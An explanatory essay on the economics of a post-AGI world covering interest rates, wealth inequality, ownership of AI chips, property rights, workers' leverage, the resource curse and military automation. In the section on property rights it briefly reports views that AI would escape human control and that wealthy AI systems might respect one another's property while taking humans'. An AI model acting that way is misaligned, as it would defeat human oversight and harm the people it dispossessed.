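"Money won't matter" can mean that prices will disappear, that today's savings will lose their value, or that nobody will enforce ownership.

An economy after AGI would probably still use prices. Even a vastly richer economy has limited steel and electricity, and somebody has to decide what to make with them. If many people, companies or AI systems trade with one another, prices show each of them how much the others want the same things. The Intelligence Curse allows one exception, a single AI that plans the whole economy. Public ownership wouldn't require such a planner, because, as Trammell and Patel point out, a state could own all the capital and still let AI-run businesses compete.

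### What today's savings would be worth

Whether savings keep their value depends on what the saver holds. Interest rates matter to almost every kind of asset, and economists have a standard theory of how AGI should affect them. In simplified form:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × growth

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. People save less if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or to have died by then, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) concludes that interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to bring explosive growth or to wipe out humanity.

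Their data imply values of γ between 0.2 and 1, averaging 0.53. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would add about 15 percentage points to the interest rate. Existing holders of long-term bonds would lose heavily. A promise of $1,000 in 20 years is worth $673 at an interest rate of 2% but only $149 at 10%.

The theory doesn't even predict whether share prices would rise or fall. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. If dividends grow at a steady rate, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the growth rate. The table applies this formula to a share that will pay a $4 dividend next year.

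| Dividend growth | Return investors demand | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | $100 |
| 10% | 13% | $133 |
| 10% | 22% | $33 |

In the last row, the share price has fallen by two-thirds, although the company is doing far better than before. This is worse for owners who have to sell than for those who can wait, because the yearly dividend grows to over $10 within a decade. Trammell and Patel therefore base their forecast on dividends rather than share prices.

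Chow and colleagues give further reasons why shares in AI companies could disappoint. The most successful company may be private, with no shares that ordinary investors can buy. A company might promise in advance to give away profits above some limit, or a government might take it over. Shares, like all other assets, would also be worthless if AI killed everyone. Land could rise sharply in value if machines can replace workers but not land, though higher interest rates would tend to lower its price.

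Shares can still serve as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers people who buy AI shares because they would do well if AI took those people's jobs. The insurance is incomplete because households can't trade shares in the private companies that own much of the AI capital. People who have only their wages are also the least able to afford it.

### What bond markets have done so far

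Interest rates don't yet show investors betting on AGI in the way the theory predicts. Chow and colleagues estimate that US real rates at the end of 2022 were consistent with growth of about 2.6% a year over the following decade, though they warn against taking that number too seriously. Growth expectations explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in interest rates in their data. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why the growth that Silicon Valley expects isn't visible in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

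New AI models even seem to push interest rates down. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around the dates of 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

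In the simplest model, this means each release made investors expect slightly slower growth or a slightly smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations that are consistent with faster growth. AI profits may go to rich households that save most of the money and want to invest it safely, or the profits may make government debt safer by improving public finances. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

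Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much depends on who gets the gains. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's wealth on the day AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls, and competition to be rich by then raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. In the later model, growth jumps from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). A saver with bonds would do well in the first case and badly in the second, and economists can't yet say which is closer to the truth.

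### How full automation would widen inequality

Economists often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Wages keep income much more equal than wealth. If wages shrank to almost nothing and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

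Rich and poor people own different kinds of assets. Property, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A modest house doesn't help make chips or robots, and its location may lose value if nobody needs to live near a job. Rich people own far more of the companies that would benefit. The Gini coefficient for public shares is at least about 0.9, and about 42% of Americans owned none in 2022.

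Private companies are even harder to buy into. Their share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect this to continue because companies' value increasingly lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge. A large investor can afford to send experts to examine it, whereas small investors on a stock exchange would have to guess. Small investors can get some of the gains indirectly, for instance by owning shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI.

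If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and faced the same tax rate, inequality would stop rising at some very high level. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95 as an illustration. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to Laine, describes the same kind of fixed inequality, in which everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI and so every fortune grows at the same rate. If all wealth grows a thousandfold, somebody with $10,000 ends up with $10 million and somebody with $1 million ends up with $1 billion. Both are then rich, but the second person still has 100 times as much as the first.

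Trammell and Patel think the gap would keep widening instead, mainly because people save different amounts. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 20% a year after replacing worn-out machines. If one saves 90% of its income, its wealth grows by 18% a year. If the other saves 50%, its wealth grows by 10% a year. After 50 years, the first family has (1.18 ÷ 1.10)^50, or about 33, times as much as the second.

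| | Saves 90% | Saves 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | $1 million | $1 million |
| Spending in the first year | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Wealth after 50 years | $3.9 billion | $117 million |
| Yearly spending after 50 years | $79 million | $12 million |

The thrifty family spends less than the other for the first 23 years, then overtakes it. At a return of 5%, the same difference in saving would make the thrifty family only 2.6 times richer than the other after 50 years. Today, saving by the rich also makes capital more plentiful, which lowers its return and raises wages, so the gap widens more slowly. Full automation would remove most of this effect.

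Small differences in returns compound in the same way. If both families saved 90% but one earned 24% through investments that the other couldn't buy, that family would end up about 4.5 times richer.

How fast an owner's wealth grows also depends on how much risk they take. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double in a year or to lose half its value. The average gain is 25%, but an owner who puts everything into it gains nothing over a typical pair of years, because one doubling and one halving cancel out. An owner who keeps half in cash and rebalances every year typically gains about 6% a year. The *Kelly rule* is a formula for the split that gives the fastest long-run growth. In Trammell and Patel's account, the people who eventually own nearly everything are those who start out richest, save the most and invest roughly by this rule.

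The second family still ends up rich, with $117 million. The people with real reason to worry are those who start with nothing and can't earn wages. *Dos Capital*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), argues that extreme inequality would be acceptable if everyone were secure and comfortable. He would happily live on a thousand times what he has now, without ageing, while other people owned galaxies. The better objection, he writes, is that great wealth turns into power over everyone else. A family that can outspend the other 33 to 1 on lawyers, lobbyists or scarce land can take things from it that comfort doesn't make up for.

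### Heirs and poor countries

Most people now build their savings from wages, so a new generation can catch up with an old one. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had, how many children they had and how much they passed on. Fortunes have often ended with an heir who spent everything, but that heir's children could get jobs. Trammell and Patel write that in an automated economy, a family that lost its fortune could hardly ever recover.

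They therefore expect rich people to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending too fast. Charitable foundations could also grow. US foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but one that earned 20% would still grow by about 15%. thezvi doubts that inheritance would matter much, because AI that advanced would probably also cure ageing. The original owners would then keep their fortunes, which would do little to help others catch up.

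Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. Over roughly the past 75 years, they have grown faster than rich ones on average because they had many workers who became far more productive with modern equipment. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000. If machines need no workers, an extra machine is no more useful in the poor country than in the rich one. If both countries save the same share of their income, the rich one stays 20 times as rich.

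Foreign companies might build robot factories in a poor country for its land or sunlight. This would raise its GDP, but most of the profits would go abroad. Natural resources give limited protection against this, since foreigners already own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

### Who owns AI chips today

Ownership of AI hardware is already very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though it has elsewhere put their combined share at about two-thirds. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it in chips Google designed itself.

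All five companies are American. If the 71% estimate is right, owners in all other countries together hold less than 29%, because the remainder also includes other American companies. But American owners can keep their chips abroad. A company in Seattle can own a chip in an Emirati data centre, while the government in Abu Dhabi controls the site and the electricity.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the best-known AI models, rent almost all their compute from the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. It reports that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, and Anthropic probably had over a million. The world total was roughly 20 million, so OpenAI's share was about 9% and Anthropic's was probably at least 5%.

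Both companies are trying to rely less on the firms that rent them computing power. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the AI labs are themselves becoming giant data centre companies.

Cloud companies ran 48% of the world's total data centre capacity at the end of 2025, but leased about 40% of that capacity from other owners, according to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*.

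### Four kinds of control over one chip

Owning a chip is different from deciding what it does. Suppose a retired teacher's pension fund has shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google rents one of its chips to Anthropic. The teacher has an indirect financial stake in the chip, but Anthropic chooses what to run on it.

The teacher is one of the chip's ultimate owners. She gets a tiny part of the profit and, through the fund, a tiny part of the vote. If chips become more profitable, she earns more, but she has no say in who uses this one. Even a shareholder with 1% of Alphabet has no right to use 1% of its chips.

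Epoch AI notes that Google's managers divide the company's chips among Google DeepMind, its other businesses and outside customers. When chips are scarce, their choices determine which AI companies can grow, so a manager with hardly any shares can have more influence over AI than a billionaire who owns an index fund.

Anthropic decides which model runs on a chip it rents and which of its own customers to serve first, but only until the contract ends. A company that rents nearly all its compute from a competitor has to worry that the competitor won't renew, although a provider that cut off a large customer would lose a lot of revenue and frighten its other customers.

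Governments can have power over the machines without owning them. They can tax the profits, refuse the data centre a power connection or forbid Google to sell the chip's services abroad. They also run the courts that make the teacher's shares and Anthropic's contract worth something.

Ownership of compute is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated control over AI is. Millions of people own small stakes in the five companies, which makes control look more dispersed than it is. But several companies and more than one government can each block a use of the chips, so none of them controls everything.

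### Whether property rights would last

A family fortune can grow for 50 years only if somebody enforces the family's claims throughout. thezvi accepts that inequality would grow without limit under Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but finds those assumptions hard to believe. They include that people would stay in charge of their investments even though AI understood the world far better than they did, and that states would respect private property on any scale, perhaps up to whole galaxies. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, who compares claiming to own things in a world of superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

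The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with fantastic abilities that still obeys people and 2025 property law. He thinks it more realistic that AI would escape human control. If people did keep control and everything became abundant, he would expect their ideas about property to change considerably.

People could also lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law. If AI systems may own property, they can save more of their income than people can, because they don't need holidays or school fees. In the earlier example, an AI that saved 99% of its income would end up about 71 times as rich as the family that saved 50%. If AI systems may not own property, people have to hold everything for them, which thezvi thinks would make it hard for the systems to do business. If AI systems did become very rich, he suspects they might respect one another's property but take ours,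 as powerful groups have often done to rich but powerless ones.

Trammell and Patel present their essay as exploring what follows from certain assumptions, so these objections don't refute its arithmetic, but they do change how much weight it deserves. Suppose an owner has a 2% chance each year of losing everything to a war, a revolution, a hostile government or an AI system. The chance of keeping the fortune for 50 years is then about 36%. If the annual risk is 5%, that chance is below 8%. Since AGI would disrupt both the economy and the balance of military power, 2% a year doesn't seem especially pessimistic.

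Trammell and Patel consider whether AI might instead make the world more stable, by helping states prevent the upheavals that used to destroy fortunes. Much of the disagreement is about whether this would happen. A government strong enough to protect every fortune for centuries would also be strong enough to seize them, so the owners would depend on its goodwill. Present-day law is a better guide to the next ten years than to the next fifty, because courts and governments change more slowly than technology and most powerful people have property they want to keep.

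### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government has already shown how much the owners of advanced AI depend on it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October.

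Anthropic still owned its models, and its investors still owned the company, but for 19 days it couldn't offer the public its best products. A company in that position still has to pay for the chips it has contracted to rent. The value of a share in an AI company therefore depends partly on whether the government lets the company sell what it makes.

The government acted shortly after an executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for giving officials early access to new models. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

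The Intelligence Curse expects top AI companies to become as powerful as states. This episode is evidence against that, at least for now, because Anthropic had some of the most capable AI in the world and still complied within days. The episode also supports the doubts about property rights, though the threat came from an ordinary government department rather than a superintelligent machine. Nineteen days is far short of confiscation, and the government let the company resume its business. But customers in Brazil or Germany who relied on the two models had no vote in US elections, and they could not easily find a replacement because American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

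## The bargaining power of workers and taxpayers

Most people own too little capital for it to give them influence. Employers and governments listen to them largely because they do work that others need and pay taxes on their earnings. Automation weakens both sources of bargaining power, and it can do so before anyone loses a job.

### A strike at a port

Imagine a port with 1,000 dockers who each earn $400 a day. After paying for everything except their wages, the port makes $1.5 million a day. If the dockers strike, it loses that $1.5 million but saves $400,000 in wages, so each day costs it $1.1 million. If finding and training replacements takes 60 working days, the dockers can threaten a loss of $66 million, or $88 per docker per day over a three-year contract of 750 working days. The port would do better to grant any smaller rise than to sit out the strike.

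The dockers' leverage in a strike depends on how much output stops, how long the port needs to replace them, and how long they can live without pay. If their savings run out after 30 days, they can threaten only half as much lost output.

The table compares this port with three others. In the automated ports, machines move the containers, and 50 people supervise and repair the machines for the same $400 a day.

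| Port | Workers | Output that stops | Days to replace strikers | Cost of the strike | Daily rise per worker that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1,000 | 100% | 60 | $66 million | $88 |
| Manual, but robots could take over quickly | 1,000 | 100% | 20 | $22 million | $29 |
| Automated, staff easy to replace | 50 | 10% | 5 | $0.65 million | $17 |
| Automated, staff hard to replace | 50 | 100% | 60 | $89 million | $2,368 |

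In the second port every docker still has a job, but their leverage has fallen by two-thirds because the owner has an alternative. In the last port, the 950 dockers who have left have no work to withhold, but the 50 who remain can demand far more than the original 1,000 could, because nobody else knows how to restart the cranes after a fault. Partial automation can therefore increase the few remaining workers' leverage, which gives the owner a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

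The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. In the earlier example of a town with ten workers and plenty of compute, a general strike would cut output by only about 7%.

### What a government gains from people who earn wages

A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to look after workers. Suppose an extra year of school costs $15,000 and raises a person's pay by $4,000 a year. At a tax rate of 35%, the government collects another $1,400 a year and recovers its money in about 11 years. Medical treatment that gets someone back to work can pay for itself in the same way. If employers no longer need educated people, the extra year may still be good for the student, but the government won't recover its money.

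Taxpayers can also make collection difficult by hiding income, working less or emigrating, so rulers do better if people pay willingly. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes a common argument that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings wanted more tax. It also cites a sceptic, John Waterbury, who finds that heavy taxes in the Middle East led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

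Governments of rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. In 2023, personal income taxes made up about 24.5% of tax revenue on average in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, and corporate income taxes made up 11.9%, according to figures in the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. Social security contributions, which employers and workers pay mostly on wages, brought in roughly another quarter. Some personal income tax falls on pensions and investments, so somewhat less than half of all tax revenue comes directly from work. Workers also pay sales taxes when they spend their wages.

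Governments' reliance on taxing labour has been growing. The OECD (2025) reports that between 2023 and 2024, social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 OECD countries and revenue from personal income tax rose in 28, partly because governments raised effective tax rates on labour.

If wages fell, these governments could stay solvent by taxing the owners of machines, but they would then depend on those owners rather than on workers. A finance minister who collected half of all revenue from ten AI companies would have to listen to those companies, and would lose little if everyone else were unhealthy or uneducated.

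### The intelligence curse

The Intelligence Curse, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, builds a broader argument on this change in incentives. It gives three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas led people to value the individual more. Growing wealth and better technology made it affordable to help the poor. And states that gave their people freedom and education became richer and stronger than their rivals.

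AI would make help even more affordable, and its effect on people's ideals is hard to predict. But it would remove the third reason, because a state could compete using data centres and robots, regardless of its people's condition. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the *intelligence curse*.

The *resource curse* is the tendency of many countries with oil or minerals to have slower growth, more civil war and less democracy. A few thousand people can run an oil industry that pays for a whole government. The ruler can use the money to keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay for security forces, with little need for a productive population. Governments funded by data centres could face the same incentives. Even rulers who weren't cruel might neglect their people, because states that spent heavily on people who added nothing to output might fall behind states that spent the money on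 machines.

Drago and Laine doubt that voters would correct this by redistributing wealth. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes every large reduction to total war, revolution, the collapse of a state or a pandemic. They expect foreigners to do even worse than citizens. Countries would find it politically difficult to pay a basic income to people abroad, and would have less reason to admit immigrants whose work they didn't need.

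### Whether oil weakens democracy

The argument relies on oil states, so it matters whether oil harms democracy. Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. He tested whether fuel exports as a share of GDP predicted a state's score five years later, controlling for its income, its previous score and several other differences. Fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, the level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered the predicted score by 1.5 points.

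Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the idea that income is less harmful to democracy when it depends on many people's work, although farm exports also bring governments less money. Ross also found some support for the argument about taxes, since states that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic. But allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so the loss of taxpayers' leverage probably explains a small part of that effect.

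Such comparisons can mislead because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. When Ross compared countries only with their own past, a method called *fixed effects*, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in 2011. They collected data going back to 1800, used fixed effects and found no resource curse. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that resources had helped, or at least not harmed, democracy in 45 of them.

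Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. Oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half the rate afterwards. Andersen and Ross also point out that following 53 resource-rich countries reveals little without a comparison group, because those countries had become slightly more democratic while countries without oil had made much more progress. The political scientist Lall later filled in missing data with statistical estimates, and his results also support a resource curse that began after the nationalisations.

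More evidence comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracks 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy became more common. But these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

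Latin America is an exception to the pattern. Its oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, according to research by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*.

There is good evidence that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980, but little evidence that it destroys established democracies. Ross's model predicts that a new oil field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. If AI has similar effects, people in poor autocracies have more to fear from it than people in the United States.

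Oil became a problem for democracy once governments received the profits directly. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its people would resemble an oil state of the 1980s in this respect. Leaving the profits with AI companies would instead give the companies' owners more leverage.

### Norway's oil money and Norway's workers

Norway is the usual example of an oil country that escaped the resource curse, and Drago and Laine's best-case scenario for life after AGI is a richer, more unequal and less socially mobile Norway. Norway saves its oil revenue in a public investment fund and draws on the fund each year to cover the gap between its other revenue and public spending. That gap was 26.8% of central government spending in the proposed 2026 budget, up from 21.5% in 2024, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

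Norway shows that a democracy can receive a large income that few people work for and still spend it on everyone. But it had firmly established democratic institutions before it found oil, and revenue other than oil money still pays for almost three-quarters of central government spending. Much of that revenue comes from people who work, so politicians still have strong reasons to keep the population educated and healthy. If Norway's economy were automated, they would need to keep doing so without those reasons.

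Norway's growing reliance on the fund is already causing some concern. The OECD reports a debate there about whether to add a rule limiting spending, partly because the fund could suddenly lose value.

### Garfinkel's "valley of democracy"

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, bases his argument on the long history of states rather than on oil states. His 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* starts from the observation that states have existed for about five thousand years and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Trends lasting about two centuries have often reversed. Ancient Greek democracy lasted a couple of hundred years, and European witch-hunting rose and disappeared over a similar period.

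Garfinkel then considers why democracy spread when it did, using a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from what voters want, or much to fear from a revolt. In farming societies, the rich lived off land, which poor voters could easily divide among themselves. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from some redistribution, such as public schools that gave them better workers. People who had moved to cities could also organise more easily, and states needed them for mass armies.

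Full automation would reverse much of this. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would lose their force, and machines might suppress protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because voters living on welfare payments might demand a large part of the owners' wealth. Garfinkel compares the period between industrialisation and automation, in which people live today, to a valley where democracy grows.

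Garfinkel estimates about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, if people and states still exist. He warns readers not to take the number too seriously. One reader replied that the estimate should stay closer to 50% until somebody has counted how many two-century trends reversed, and Garfinkel welcomed the idea of collecting such data. He also admits that the economic theory leaves many cases unexplained. India, for instance, became a democracy while most of its people still worked on farms.

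### Why states support people who don't work

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value. These transfers support the old and the disabled, so states don't help only the people whose work they need. A society could support everyone in the same way indefinitely.

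They also explain how such an arrangement could last without much generosity. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others' taxes pay for the courts that punish the cheat. Each rich person pays because the others would act against anyone who didn't. The same pressure could keep the owners of robots paying for everyone else.

The elderly are a weaker counterexample than they seem. Most paid taxes during their careers, and current workers support pensions partly because they expect to need one. Without pensions, many workers would also have to support their own parents. People who have been severely disabled since birth are a better test, because no employer ever needed them and they may never have paid much tax. Rich countries support them too, but they are a small part of the population. Supporting everybody would cost much more and depend on far fewer taxpayers. Trammell and Ho accept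 that an unexpected shock or a new bargain among the rich could end such support.

Pensioners do show that people can have political power without work to withhold. They have votes, and politicians who cut pensions risk losing office.

### Law, habit and the cost of redistribution

Democratic institutions may be strong enough to survive the loss of the conditions that helped create them. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds, using evidence from 1920 to 2019, that even determined demagogues struggle to stop parties from competing, and that democracies have survived periods of decline more often than they have collapsed. Treisman (2021) estimates an extremely low risk of democratic breakdown in the United States, far lower than in any democracy that has failed.

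Both studies also find that economic development protects democracy, but development has usually meant a large, skilled workforce as well as a high income. Kuwait has long had the income without becoming a full democracy. If AI made countries much richer without relying on people's work, we can't tell from the century of evidence whether that wealth would protect their democracies.

Automation could also reduce the output lost to redistribution. Today, high taxes on wages can reduce output because they give people less reason to work. Suppose a country produces $100 of goods with labour alone, and a 60% tax leads people to work 30% less. Output falls to $70, of which the government collects $42. Taxing the earnings from robots doesn't make the robots work less. Their owners may invest less, which would slow growth, but production would not depend on wages high enough to persuade people to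 work.

If redistribution has lower economic costs, the owners lose one of the best arguments against taking most of their wealth. Garfinkel therefore expects them to resist democracy more, and in his account they may also become more able to prevent redistribution.

### Leverage without a job

People without jobs could still vote, spend money, own assets and disrupt production. The right to vote is the most widely shared of these powers and doesn't weaken when wages fall, but it matters only as long as officials and security forces respect election results. Shareholders also vote on company decisions, but in proportion to the shares they own, so the poorer half of Americans would have almost no say in companies unless ownership became much more equal.

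Whether spending gives people leverage depends on where their money comes from. Suppose a government taxes AI companies $100 and gives the money to citizens, who spend it all on the companies' products. The companies get the $100 back in sales but use $60 of steel, electricity and machine time to make the products. If the transfer ended, the companies as a group would lose $100 in sales, save $100 in tax and keep the $60 of resources, so they would be better off without these customers.

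While the tax remained, a boycott would still cost the companies the $40 profit on those sales. But the customers' leverage would come from the government's power to tax, so it couldn't protect them from a government that stopped using that power. Wage earners are in a stronger position, because a company that stops paying them also loses their work.

Spending gives people leverage over individual companies. If customers move $100 of purchases from one company to a rival, the first company loses $40 of profit and the rival gains it. Companies would therefore still compete to please people who lived on transfers. Some companies would also defend the transfers. If the tax that funded them fell on chip owners and people spent the money on food, food producers would have a good reason to oppose cuts.

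Disruption may become more powerful in some ways, because automated production concentrates valuable equipment in a few places. By the earlier figures, a gigawatt data centre holds about 600,000 B200 chips. Renting out 80% of them at the November 2026 price would bring in about $110 million a day. Cutting the data centre's power for a day could cost a hundred times as much as a day's strike at the manual port. The loss would be smaller if some customers had cheaper long contracts or if the owners moved some of the work elsewhere.

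Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen and Miranda Bogen, who founded a research group on AI governance. Both think economic disruption from AI could provoke popular opposition. Resistance would be more effective early on, while many protesters still had jobs and could also strike.

A blockade is riskier than a strike because people who block a data centre have to be there in person, while strikers can stay at home. The government can send police or soldiers to remove the blockaders. How long they can hold out depends partly on whether the police and soldiers are willing to do this, and on whether the government could use machines instead.

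## Military robots and the need for soldiers

Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them. They have to recruit soldiers, feed and pay them, and persuade them to risk their lives or fire on a crowd that may include their neighbours. Soldiers can refuse, as elite troops did when ordered to storm the Russian parliament building during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. The coup collapsed within days. Robots that could fight and police the streets would free rulers from this dependence.

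### Mass armies and what citizens got for serving in them

States needed soldiers most between about 1860 and 1970. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army mostly ate what it could find along its route, so an army of millions would have starved. Railways could bring food and ammunition from far away, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces. After 1859, when France first used railways heavily in a war, armies at war were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform more than doubled, rising by about two percentage points.

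Paying so many people enough to volunteer would have required ruinous taxes, so governments conscripted them. Governments also gradually stopped letting rich men buy a replacement or claim an exemption. In the data, conscription became universal in Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916.

Governments that asked this much of people often gave them something in return. A handful of countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of the First World War. Onorato and colleagues cite studies that link the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the income share of the rich. Many scholars also think these wars helped create the welfare state.

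However, the paper's statistics explain the size of armies, not the concessions. Industrialisation, trade unions and fear of revolution encouraged similar reforms in the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much military service contributed. A mass army also does not require democracy, since the Soviet Union mobilised millions of people without free elections.

Rulers with enough money could sometimes avoid depending on their own people for soldiers by hiring foreigners. In the seventeenth century, foreigners made up about half of the Dutch army and more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in several important battles. A robot army would let any government that could afford the machines avoid this dependence.

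New technology appears to have shrunk armies once already. After 1970, as missiles and other precision weapons spread, the share of people that great powers mobilised for war fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Onorato and colleagues are less sure of the cause of this decline, partly because great powers have fought few wars since then. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking away anybody's vote or pension. This is some evidence that concessions can outlast the need for soldiers. But the US government still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and full automation would end that need too.

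### When rulers concede and when they repress

Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory Garfinkel draws on, explain such concessions as a response to the threat of revolt. Suppose a country has a yearly income of $100, of which a small elite gets $40 and everyone else gets $60. If the others revolt, they take everything, but the fighting destroys $25, so they end up with $75 instead of $60. In general, they gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income (here 40%) is larger than the share the revolt would destroy (25%).

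The elite can prevent the revolt by giving up $15, or it can use force. It will concede if force would cost $20 and repress if force would cost $10. Handing out money may not be enough, because the elite could stop paying once the crowds went home. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites extend the vote because that is much harder to take back.

Military robots could make repression cheaper, since the elite wouldn't need to pay soldiers or worry about their loyalty. Robots could also make revolt more destructive, because people would have to fight machines to reach the factories. A rising share of income going to capital would also give the elite more to lose. The table shows these effects with made-up numbers.

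| Situation | Elite's income | Income a revolt destroys | Concession needed | Cost of repression | Cheapest choice for the elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers and soldiers | $40 | $25 | $15 | $20 | Concede |
| Robots make repression cheaper | $40 | $25 | $15 | $5 | Repress |
| Robots make revolt more destructive | $40 | $45 | None | $5 | Do nothing |
| Full automation, human soldiers | $90 | $25 | $65 | $20 | Repress |
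| Full automation, robot soldiers | $90 | $45 | $45 | $5 | Repress |

If everything except the army were automated, the elite would rather pay the soldiers $20 than give everyone else $65. But the soldiers would then be in the same position as the 50 technicians who ran the automated port, and could demand almost the whole $65. This would probably lead to rule by the army rather than democracy, so the elite would have a strong reason to automate the army next.

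The calculation assumes that a revolt always succeeds, which is doubtful against a robot army. If people had one chance in ten of winning $75 and otherwise ended up with nothing, a revolt would be worth $7.50 on average. They would do better to keep the $10 they already had, even though the elite took 90% of all income.

However, a real elite consists of many people, and they don't all act only to limit their losses. Some owners would refuse to have protesters shot, and others would want to keep their customers. Concessions could also become easier to accept, because if automation made the economy ten times larger, a tenth of its income would equal everything the country used to produce.

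In existing democracies, the elite would have to take power back from voters. If voters taxed away half of the elite's $90 a year, a coup could save the elite $45 a year. Today, the elite would need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate.

### Military strength from factories

Drago and Laine argue that states would no longer gain a competitive advantage from looking after their people, and this applies to war as well as to wealth. With automated factories and weapons, a country's strength would depend much more on industrial output than on a large, healthy and motivated population. Binder points out that US war planners funded the early input-output tables, the kind he uses to estimate growth, to find out how fast industry could switch to making arms.

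If output per person is the same, a country of 100 million people can make 20 times as many weapons as a country of 5 million. If the smaller country automates first and doubles its output every year while the larger country's output stays the same, it catches up in a little over four years. If both automate, a two-year head start means a fourfold lead for as long as both keep doubling their output every year.

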